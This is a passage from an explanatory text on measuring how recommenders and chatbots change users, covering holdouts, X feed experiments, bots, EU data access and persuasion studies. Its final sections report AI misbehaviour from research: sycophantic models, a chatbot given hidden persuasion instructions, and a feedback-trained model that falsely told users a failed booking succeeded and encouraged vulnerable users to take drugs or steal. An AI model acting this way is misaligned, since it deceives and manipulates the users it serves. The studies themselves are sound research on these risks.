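personalization effect = Y(F₂, V₁) − Y(F₁, V₁) = 35 − 32 = 3 points

The *direct effect* is the effect of switching the recommender on for people who have never had it. The *user learning effect* comes from viewers changing while the basis for their recommendations stays the same. The *personalization effect* comes from the recommender responding to the new history while the viewers stay the same. The three add up to the 9 points that a long holdout measures, and the direct and personalization effects together make up the 5 points that come from the feed.

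A cookie-cookie-day test compares long-exposed viewers on F₂ with fresh viewers on F₁, which gives 35 − 28 = 7 points. This difference includes the personalization effect as well as the learning. The error can also go the other way, so that a feature people are learning to like appears to put them off.

Google has seen this in one of its advertising recommenders. In several studies it measured user learning with personalization on, and again with past behaviour removed from the choice of ads. The more the two groups' personalization had differed, the further apart the two measurements were, and in the expected direction. Google keeps its measure of that difference private, so the result shows that the bias is real, but other companies can't use it to estimate the size of their own.

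### Three ways to hold the feed still

Turning personalization off during measurement removes the bias but makes the service worse for everyone in the test. Three other designs leave personalization on and control whose history it uses.

*CCD-Switch* adds a group that gets the new version throughout, but with recommendations based on other people's histories. The service matches each member with someone in the fresh group who behaved similarly before the experiment, and uses that person's history in place of hers. Her tastes can change while her feed stays as it would be for someone without the exposure. The gap between this group and the fresh group estimates user learning, and the gap between the fully exposed group and this one estimates the personalization effect. The design assumes that the matched person's history is close to the one she would have had without the exposure. The matches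 should improve when there are more people to choose from.

*CCD-Freeze* is easier to run. The extra group keeps its own history, but the service stops updating it on the day the experiment begins. This assumes that people's histories would have changed little without the new version, which is reasonable over a few weeks. The assumption is wrong over the true-crime year, because 6 points of the rise would have happened anyway. Only the fresh group's histories would contain that rise, so the two groups would again see different feeds. Viewers who joined in January would also have no history to freeze.

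The third design, *Clustered-CCD*, needs no extra group. The service sorts viewers into fixed clusters with similar tastes and bases recommendations on the whole cluster's history, so long-exposed and fresh viewers in a cluster get much the same feed. Cluster assignment must be independent of treatment assignment and can't change in response to what viewers do during the test. Each viewer still affects her own feed slightly through her share of the cluster's history. The service can reduce this effect by using larger clusters or by leaving each viewer's own history out of her recommendations.

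Clustering also requires user learning to be the same size on every feed. In the swap test it was 4 points on one feed and 6 on another, so a clustered experiment on the true-crime service would probably give a figure between the two. The experiment also couldn't measure the personalization effect. The service would need a separate long test without clusters for that.

A simulation of the film service with 4,000 users compares the designs. Each user gets one recommendation in each of 50 periods, and a label raises the chance that she watches an award winner by 50 percentage points. Users' tastes never change, so the correct user learning effect is zero. The standard cookie-cookie-day design still produced a positive estimate. All three modified designs estimated about zero, and so did the standard design with personalization off, though its users watched fewer of the films it recommended.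 Clustered-CCD overestimated the direct effect because the clusters' shared histories filled everyone's feed with award winners, the films on which labels have the most effect. Under CCD-Switch and CCD-Freeze, the extra group got too many ordinary films.

The simulated conditions suited the new designs. Users fell into four natural clusters, which the matching and the clustering both used, and their tastes were fixed, so a frozen history could hardly go out of date. The designs also assume that the recommendation software does not retrain during the experiment. Real systems usually do, which introduces the same symbiosis bias that affects holdouts. Musgrave, Han and Gupta point out in *Measuring Service-Level Learning Effects in Search Via Query-Randomized Experiments* that search engines rank items partly by past click rates, and generally share those rates among all the groups in a test.

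Separating the effects also helps with forecasting, since people and software learn at different speeds. Another simulation has a direct effect of +5, a personalization effect that grows towards +1 and a user learning effect that falls towards −3. After five days the total is still about 5, but it will eventually settle at 3. By day 40, personalization has reached 95% of its final value and user learning only 63%. An analyst who fits a separate curve to each can still estimate the final values with little error, but only if the shape of the curves is known, as it was in the simulation. Google had evidence for the shape in advertising, but a taste for true crime may not grow the same way.

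### A campaign that changed the feed

Without such a design, it is hard to tell a changed user from a changed feed, as the bedtime campaign on the Chinese video platform shows. People stayed up later for weeks after the campaign, and Luo and colleagues attribute this mainly to what the recommender learned rather than to a change in the users.

The researchers followed 100,000 users from the group with the boost and 100,000 from the group without it. Of the first group, 18.5% received a clip, compared with 2.3% of the second. Total time on the app rose by 2.2% during the campaign and stayed almost 1% higher for about six weeks. If only those who received a clip because of the boost changed their behaviour, their late-night use rose by 93% of the sample average. That figure is so large partly because a third of the sample never opened the app at night that week, which pulls the average down.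 The boost could not reach those users, and they showed no change in total use.

Over the eight weeks after the boost, games made up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations than in the other group, and books a 2.4% smaller share. The system may have found tastes people already had, but the clips might also have worked as advertisements, giving people a new interest in celebrities that the system then responded to.

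To tell these apart, Luo and colleagues split viewing in each category into two factors:

share played = share recommended × conversion rate

The conversion rate is how readily users play the videos the system recommends. Advertising for celebrities should raise it most for celebrity content and whatever else the same audience likes. But in those categories, the share *recommended* rose most, while conversion rates rose slightly almost everywhere, with no clear relation to celebrities. Luo and colleagues conclude that the system had changed its mix of categories and become better at choosing videos within each one. They think it unlikely that the clips made people like the platform more in general, because viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender does not select, stayed the same.

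The argument counts against advertising as the main explanation, but it is weaker as a measure of change in the users, because the conversion rate also depends on the feed. For instance, users played 0.6% more of the book videos they were shown. They may have grown keener on books, or the system may have dropped the book videos they were least likely to play. People may also watch different things at 3 a.m. than at 8 p.m., so staying up later could change the mix by itself. Luo and colleagues also cite as evidence that the share of celebrity content rose most for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of it, about whom the system had the most to learn. But those differences are small enough to be due to chance.

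The platform could have learned more by showing some users the clip without updating their profiles. If those users had also stayed up later for eight weeks, this would mean the clip had changed the users themselves. If only users with updated profiles had stayed up later, the feed would be responsible.

### What the 4 points might be

Even a perfect experiment of this kind measures a change in how people respond, which need not be a change in what they want. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a test on Microsoft's news page that replaced the button for Outlook.com, a webmail site, with one that opened a mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the one beside it by 27%. People were probably clicking out of confusion rather than enthusiasm, because their mail no longer opened as it used to. The effect shrank rapidly from day to day, probably as they worked out what had happened,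 and Microsoft stopped the test early. Users presumably felt the same about email throughout.

Ads blindness may be similar. Someone who has clicked on several bad ads and now ignores them all may still want the same products, but no longer expects to find them in ads. Ad quality drives the effect, which suggests that much of it is a loss of trust.

The 4-point gap between exposed and holdout viewers on the video service could come from habit, from knowledge of which true-crime series are good, or from trust in the service's choices in that genre, which would make exposed viewers readier to try an unfamiliar title. The service could test for each. To test for knowledge, it could give a random half of both groups a guide to the best series in every genre. If the gap fell to 3 points among those who read it, knowledge probably accounted for about one point. To test for habit, it could rearrange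 the screen to interrupt the routine, and to test for trust, it could have both groups choose among unfamiliar titles on a site that doesn't carry its name. A gap that remained in all three tests would be much better evidence of a change in taste. Habit would still be the hardest to rule out, because someone who has watched true crime every night for a year may now enjoy an evening less without it.

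## Auditing a recommender from outside

Holdouts and feed swaps need the company's cooperation, because only the company can decide which feed each person gets. Outside researchers can instead pay users to change their own settings, rearrange the feed after it reaches a user's browser, run automated accounts, or use a legal right to the platform's data. Some of these methods measure only *exposure*, which is what people see. Others also measure *behaviour*, which is what people do, or *attitude*, which is what people think or feel and which researchers usually learn by asking.

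| Method | Exposure | Behaviour | Attitude | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay users to switch feeds | Yes, if they also install recording software | Yes | Yes, by survey | Tests only feeds the platform offers |
| Rerank the feed with a browser extension | Yes | Yes | Yes, by survey | Doesn't reach the platform's phone app |
| Run automated accounts | Yes | No, because the researcher programs it | No | No person is involved |
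| Obtain platform data by law | Yes | Yes | Only if the platform has asked its users | Access is slow and uncertain |

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. The default, "For you", used an algorithm to select and order posts, including posts from accounts the user didn't follow. "Following" showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. Because users could choose their feed, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could run a randomized experiment without X's help, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid $2.50 to those who used it and returned for a second survey about seven weeks later. In all, 4,965 people completed both surveys.

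Before the experiment, 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The random assignment therefore produced two experiments, one testing the effect of switching the algorithm on for the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and the other testing the effect of switching it off for the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed.

The second survey asked people to rank policy areas by priority and to give their views on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Gauthier and colleagues combined the answers into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21. If scores on the index roughly follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

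Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The estimate was 0.02 standard deviations, also in the conservative direction, and chance could easily explain it. The estimate is fairly precise because this half of the experiment was larger. Its confidence interval, roughly −0.03 to 0.06, rules out a reversal as large as the first effect.

Some of the individual answers show the same pattern.

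| | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithm | Algorithm throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

On all three measures, people who left the algorithmic feed still resembled those who stayed on it. Neither switch had a detectable effect on partisanship or affective polarization (hostility towards the opposing party). The political effects seem to have come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

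About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers analysed everyone by the feed they were assigned, which slightly understates the effect of the feed itself. People who had to change feeds dropped out slightly more often (22.7%) than those who didn't (20.9%), but the researchers' checks suggest this doesn't explain the results.

### The accounts people keep

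Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm changes which accounts people follow, and people keep following those accounts after the algorithm is gone.

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones. It also contained 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, while those who left it didn't significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

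The chronological feed shows posts from accounts a person follows, so it also changes when they follow new ones. After seven weeks, the researchers examined the chronological feeds that participants saw or would have seen. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had been moved to the algorithm than for those who had stayed off it, a relative increase of 60%. Moving people back to the chronological feed would therefore not have restored the feed they had before.

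The evidence for each of these steps is reasonably good, but the experiment doesn't show that the followed accounts kept people's opinions in place. It also didn't switch the algorithm on for anyone and then off again. The people who showed an effect were still on the algorithmic feed when they answered the second survey. The people who left that feed had joined it before the study began, so nobody knows what their opinions would have been without it. The experiment therefore doesn't establish the claim in Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), a press release about the study, that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed.

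Those two groups may differ in other ways, because users had chosen their original feeds. Users of the chronological feed were more likely to have a college education (63% versus 56%) and used X more often. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics and found the same asymmetry. They acknowledge that traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they respond to a new one.

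Even if the mechanism is right, the lasting change might be more in the list of accounts a person follows than in the person herself. Someone whose feed is still full of conservative activists may hold her new opinions only as long as she keeps reading their posts. A researcher could test this with a browser extension that hides posts from every account she began following under the algorithm. If her opinions then drifted back, seeing those posts had been maintaining them.

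### What removal cannot recover

An audit that removes a recommender from people who have already used it misses any lasting change it made to their preferences. On the invented video service, suppose an outside researcher recruits viewers in December and pays half of them to use the baseline feed. As in the feed swap, true crime falls from 35% of their choices to 30%, and she concludes that the recommender was responsible for 5 points. She misses the 4 points of lasting change because both of her groups have it and she has no holdout to compare them with.

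She would do worse if she measured taste directly. The viewers who kept the recommender and those who gave it up would have the same acquired taste for true crime, so she might report that the recommender had no effect on what people like, although it had changed both groups.

Her experiment correctly estimates what would happen if existing viewers stopped using the recommender now. A regulator considering a rule that lets people turn ranking off may want that figure, but it is the wrong one for deciding whether ranking changed people in the first place.

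To measure the full shift in preferences that a recommender causes, an outside auditor needs people who have not yet used it. On an established platform, such people are scarce and unusual. Even X's chronological users may have used the algorithmic feed earlier, and if so, switching them back to it would understate its original effect. Twitter's internal holdout included people who had not used the algorithmic feed, but the published research recorded only what they saw. An auditor could try to recruit people who are about to join a platform and pay them to use one feed from the first day, but would need a great many candidates to find enough.

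### The Facebook and Instagram result

The best-known experiment of this kind tested only the removal of algorithmic feeds. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to switch some Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds. According to a summary by Gauthier and colleagues, the change substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes.

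The participants in the experiment were existing users, and the ranking may already have influenced which pages and accounts they followed and what they thought. Both groups would carry any such influence, so comparing them could not reveal it. The result therefore does not show that the algorithms had little political influence. It is what one would expect if ranking had never affected people's politics, but also if its effects persist after it is removed.

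Other factors could explain why X's algorithm had an effect and Meta's apparently did not. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts for users of both parties. An algorithm that instead promoted each side's posts to its own supporters might move the two groups in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged. Walter Quattrociocchi, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), considers the findings complementary and attributes the difference to the platforms' dynamics and business models.

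The studies also ran at different times. During a presidential election, people hear about politics from so many sources that one feed may matter less than it did in the summer of 2023. Some of the studies' questions differed as well. Gauthier and colleagues measured policy priorities and views on current events partly because they expected these to shift more easily than party loyalty, which did not change in either study.

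None of these differences can explain the asymmetry within the X experiment, since both halves were run on the same platform, in the same weeks, with the same questions. The half in which people left the algorithm showed no political effect, which matches what the Meta researchers reported. This is good evidence that removing an algorithm can have no measured effect even when exposure to it had a real one. But establishing whether Facebook's algorithm had such an effect would require an experiment on people who had never used it.

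Experiments in which people leave a platform offer some indirect support. Deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced users' political polarization. Deactivation during the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, although the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Gauthier and colleagues point out that deactivation, unlike switching to a chronological feed, cuts people off from the accounts they follow. But deactivation also removes friends' posts and frees up time, so losing those accounts may not explain the effects.

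### Reranking a feed in the browser

Researchers who pay people to switch feeds can test an algorithm only as a whole, and only against the alternatives the platform offers. A browser extension lets them change one feature of a feed and leave the rest alone.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 presidential campaign. When a participant opened the "For You" feed, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to the researchers' server, where a language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least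 four of the eight counted as hostile. The server then sent back the reordered feed, which took about three seconds the first time.

The researchers ran two randomized experiments in parallel. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for half of them, which reduced the number they saw by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts to the feeds of half of them, which increased the number they saw by 23%. The researchers took the added posts from other participants' feeds because they had no access to X's full stock of posts. Each experiment lasted ten days, and the extension changed nothing for the first three so that the researchers could record how people felt beforehand.

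Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The day after the experiment, those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06. Those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder, with an interval of 0.17 to 4.79. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that changes of this size correspond to three years or more of the recent rise in polarization in the United States. Both intervals almost reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller, but the results are more credible because the two experiments moved people in opposite directions.

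Short surveys inside the feed found similar effects on feelings towards the other party, and hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder. The survey after the experiment no longer detected the difference in emotions. The effect on warmth towards the other party therefore seems to have lasted longer than the effect on mood, at least until the next day. It is unknown whether it lasted beyond that. The researchers could have kept surveying people for some weeks after turning the extension off, as an equivalent of the post-period in Google's advertising experiments.

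The experiment shows that ranking can affect how people feel about the other party. It doesn't measure how much X's own ranking had affected them, because it compared X's ordinary feed with alternatives the researchers designed. The researchers targeted the kind of post they thought most likely to cause hostility, while X's algorithm changes many things at once. This difference helps explain why they found an effect on affective polarization when Gauthier and colleagues found none.

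Extensions have practical limits. Participants had to use X in a desktop browser, and the researchers admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political posts. The method also requires people to let researchers read and rearrange their feeds. But it doesn't need the platform's permission, and few participants seem to have worked out what the extension was doing. About three quarters reported that it had no noticeable effect on their experience.

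### Automated accounts

Researchers can audit a recommender using accounts run by a program, often called bots or sock puppets. They decide what each account follows or watches and record what the platform shows it. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2025) ran 120 such accounts on X for six weeks around the 2024 election and collected more than 9 million posts. Accounts that followed nobody, like those of new users, received a feed that leaned right. None of the accounts liked or replied to anything, because the platform would have adjusted its recommendations in response, making it harder to isolate their initial bias.

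Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, wanted to include that response. They drew the viewing histories of 125 YouTube users from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans. Of these users, 32 watched mostly centrist news and 93 watched far-right channels to varying degrees. Far-right histories made up only about 1% of the full set, so the researchers deliberately oversampled them.

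For each person, four bots first watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos from the history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations: one always played the first video in the sidebar, one played a random video from the sidebar, and one played a random video from the homepage. The researchers repeated the procedure up to three times for each person, because YouTube does not always recommend the same videos to accounts with identical histories.

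The bots that followed recommendations watched less-partisan videos, on average, than the bots that copied the real person. The difference was small for centrist users but large for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos, whose viewing would have been more moderate if they had let YouTube choose.

In a second experiment, bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to moderate news. In both cases, the sidebar stopped recommending far-right videos after about 30 moderate ones. The homepage took longer, especially for bots that had watched 120 videos from the far-right viewer's history.

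Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences, and that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating effect. Their evidence supports this well over the next 60 videos, and it counts against the popular idea that the recommender keeps leading people to more extreme material. But it doesn't show where the preferences came from. The real viewers had already been using YouTube, so earlier recommendations may have helped form the tastes that the researchers treat as independent of the system.

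The same thing could happen on the true-crime service. Suppose a bot copies a December viewer's history and then follows the recommendations, which span several genres. The bot may well watch less true crime than she does. An auditor would conclude that the recommender moderates her taste for true crime, even if a year of recommendations had created that taste.

More bots or longer runs wouldn't solve this problem, because a bot has no preferences to change. This makes bots useful for measuring how a platform adapts, as in the TikTok audit, but unable to measure user learning. YouTube's sidebar stopped reflecting a far-right history within 30 videos, but this doesn't show how long a person would take to lose interest. A researcher could program a bot to develop a liking for whatever it watches, but the size of the change would then be her own assumption.

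Measuring whether a recommender changes people requires human participants. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports experiments that used real YouTube videos and recommendations on an imitation of the site. Participants chose up to five videos in a session. After each video, they chose the next from four options. For some participants, three of the four shared the political slant of the last video, while for others the options were evenly balanced. The researchers then measured political attitudes and found only limited effects. Participants' choices affected what they saw next, as on the real site, but one session is very short compared with the months over which a taste might form.

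### Data that platforms must share

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to obtain data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. According to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), about 25 services now qualify, including ChatGPT, which the EU classifies as a search engine.

Article 40(12) of the Act covers public data, such as posts, which researchers request from the platform itself. Article 40(4) covers data that is not public. A policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute gives personalized recommendation histories and internal documents as examples. Recommendation histories are much closer to what an auditor needs than public data is, because they record what the platform showed each person.

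To use Article 40(4), researchers must apply to a national regulator for "vetted" status. They need to belong to a research institution and have no commercial interest in the work, but they don't have to be based in the EU. They must also show that they can protect the data and that they are studying a systemic risk to the EU, such as harm to elections or to children. A researcher studying political feeds could show such a risk more easily than one studying true crime feeds. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes most of the final decisions because most large platforms have their European base in Ireland.

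The process has produced very little since it began in October 2025. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that no researcher had yet obtained any data. In mid-September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had still not approved a single application, according to Bruns. At least one has failed, as the applicants describe in *If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026). The rules on public data have had more effect, since the Commission has fined X for breaking them.

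The right also does not seem to cover experiments. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes it as access to data that the platforms hold. On that description, a vetted researcher could ask for records of what a platform has already done, but could not require the platform to assign users to a new feed.

Existing records could still be valuable, because platforms constantly run experiments. According to Weller, researchers asked for data from these tests while the EU was working out the rules. If a regulator approved such a request, an outsider might be able to analyse a holdout that a company had never published, or use the random choices in a recommender's log as Athey and colleagues propose. However, most of the tests would be too short to detect a slow change in taste, and few would include a survey of what people think. A researcher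 could fill that gap by surveying volunteers over a year and, with their consent, linking their answers to their recommendation histories. She would then have data on the same people's exposure, behaviour and attitudes, but without random assignment she would face the same confounding as any other analyst with a log.

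## Measuring influence when the system is a chatbot

A video service chooses among existing titles, while a chatbot such as ChatGPT writes each answer on request. It does this with a language model, which is software that learns to produce text from a huge collection of examples. Suppose a viewer asks a chatbot what to watch tonight. It may suggest a true-crime series, describe it as unusually well researched, and agree with her that comedies have become lazy. Any of this could influence her, but there is no catalogue of possible answers to compare it with, and the next person who asks the same question may get a different answer. Users also hear mostly about what they ask for, so people who already like true crime will tend to hear more about it.

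### Finding something to compare it with

An auditor can measure a feed's influence by comparing it with the same posts in date order. Chatbot answers have no date order, and a randomly chosen answer can't serve as the baseline because it is useless to someone with a question. Auditors can run small experiments by comparing the effects of several answers from the same model to one question, but those answers all share the model's tendencies, so the comparison can't measure the influence of the tendencies themselves.

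Researchers have used other activities as baselines. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares persuasive chatbots with a short video of a human advocate, and with an unrelated video or a blank page. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the control group played word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 62% of the word-game group said they had kept playing, while 22% of the chatbot group said they had kept chatting. The chatbot was less habit-forming than the games, but that doesn't show whether it was habit-forming compared with doing nothing in particular.

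People who don't use chatbots are becoming hard to find. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults use AI daily. Those who have never used it are probably unusual in other ways, and they still read text that other people wrote with its help. Most experiments on chatbots therefore measure the effect of one more conversation, or of a different kind of conversation, on people chatbots may already have influenced.

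### What one conversation can do

The largest experiments concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. The researchers told each model to argue for a given position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

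The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, raised agreement by 11.8 points relative to the control group. An August 2024 version raised it by 8.6 points. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.4 points on average. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

Most of the effect faded in a longer follow-up. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had their control group chat with an AI about a neutral topic, so that both groups had talked to one. When 2,782 participants rated the same positions again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). In another of their experiments, the AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity, but about four and a half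 months later the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to donate.

Much of the persuasion in these experiments probably came from changing people's factual beliefs. Someone who hears that a higher minimum wage would not eliminate jobs may start to support it while caring about jobs as much as before. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that persuaders, human or AI, were more persuasive when they made more checkable factual claims per conversation. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

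Researchers could test whether a chatbot increased support for a policy through false claims by telling a random half of the participants afterwards which claims were false. If support fell back in that half, it had depended on false beliefs. If it didn't, the conversation may have changed what people want, although people sometimes keep a conclusion after giving up the reasons for it.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) measures something closer to a preference. A chatbot moved people's moral judgements in the direction it argued for. Two weeks later, those judgements still differed from judgements made after a neutral chat. But only about fifty people took part, and the two-week result narrowly reached statistical significance after the researchers removed two outliers.

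### When the subject has to come up by itself

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure a persuasive conversation took place, but in ordinary use the subject has to come up first. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service to test how much this matters. They recruited registered voters in three American states, let them use the service for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight weeks. One version had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

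Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from about 0 to 0.069. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. In a ballot on the question, the hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

One reason is that the hidden version rarely got its chance. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service partway through. Assignment to this version raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of assignment by that share, as with held-out viewers who switch feeds, gives

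0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

for the people who had such a conversation because of their assignment. That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. A passing remark in a chat about something else is probably much weaker than a conversation devoted to the subject.

The experiment is good evidence that results from paid conversations overstate what a hidden instruction would achieve in everyday use. It is less informative about influence that nobody planned. Velez and colleagues knew which way each user was supposed to move, so they could add up the shifts. If a chatbot agreed with everyone, supporters and opponents of basic income might move in opposite directions, and their shifts would cancel out in the average. A researcher would therefore have to measure how far apart people's views are and how certain they feel.

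### Choosing whom to confide in

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured a choice instead of an opinion. In two of the experiments, participants said whether they would prefer to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect also appeared among people who had at first wanted a human.

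In another study, run with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily for 28 days about randomly assigned types of topic. Before and after, they said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human.

| Subject of the daily conversations | Would choose AI: before | After | Would choose a human: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
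| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Not personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Because all three groups used ChatGPT, the comparison shows the effect of talking to it about personal matters, not the effect of having access to it. The "before" figures of 31.6% and 20.2% are also a reason for caution, because if the groups were of similar size, they are further apart than chance would usually put them. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 981, so uneven dropout may explain the gap. They adjusted for people's initial answers, but that can't correct for every difference between those who stayed and those who left.

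Even a change in whom people choose may come from a change in their beliefs rather than their preferences. In the five-minute experiments, talking to the AI raised people's ratings of how supportive and non-judgemental an AI is. If someone has always wanted a listener who won't judge her and discovers that a chatbot feels like one, she will choose differently even though what she wants hasn't changed.

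### How influence gets into the ratings

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and an answer can affect the person before she rates it. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users too much, is the best-documented example. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in every case, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of them.

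The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. On a 1-to-7 scale, those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The first result is a change of belief, which could explain the second, since few people apologize for something they think was justified. The baseline was another chatbot, so part of the gap may come from the less agreeable model making people doubt themselves. The version published in *Science* in 2026 reports three such experiments with 2,405 people.

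Participants also rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on these ratings would teach the model to flatter. The developer could not tell from the data whether a user liked an answer because it was good or because it had just convinced her that she was right.

Ratings can also rise because people get used to a system. Akbulut and colleagues asked 992 people to seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Over that time, participants came to find it more competent, more useful and closer to them. This happened even when the chatbot had no record of earlier sessions, so information it had gathered about them can't explain the change. The topic changed each day, which may have contributed. The participants were users, not paid raters, but a developer who compared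 ratings from the first and last days could have mistaken familiarity for an improved model.

The same may be true of style. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". Three minutes after the game, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When asked which word they preferred, they chose the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 people noticed anything about its vocabulary. A rater who has picked up a model's wording in this way might well give higher scores to answers that use it, but the experiment didn't ask anyone to rate answers, and it ended within the same session.

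### What training on approval can teach

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied repeated training on such ratings. They started with a small language model that almost always behaved well and trained it in rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when told about the failure, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users said they wanted to take drugs or steal and rewarded the model for supporting them, and it learned to encourage them.

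When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded this kind of encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The trained model often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The simulated users were easier to tell apart than real ones would be, because the researchers wrote gullibility or dependence into the vulnerable users' descriptions. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can produce such targeting, but not how often it does so in chatbots that people use.

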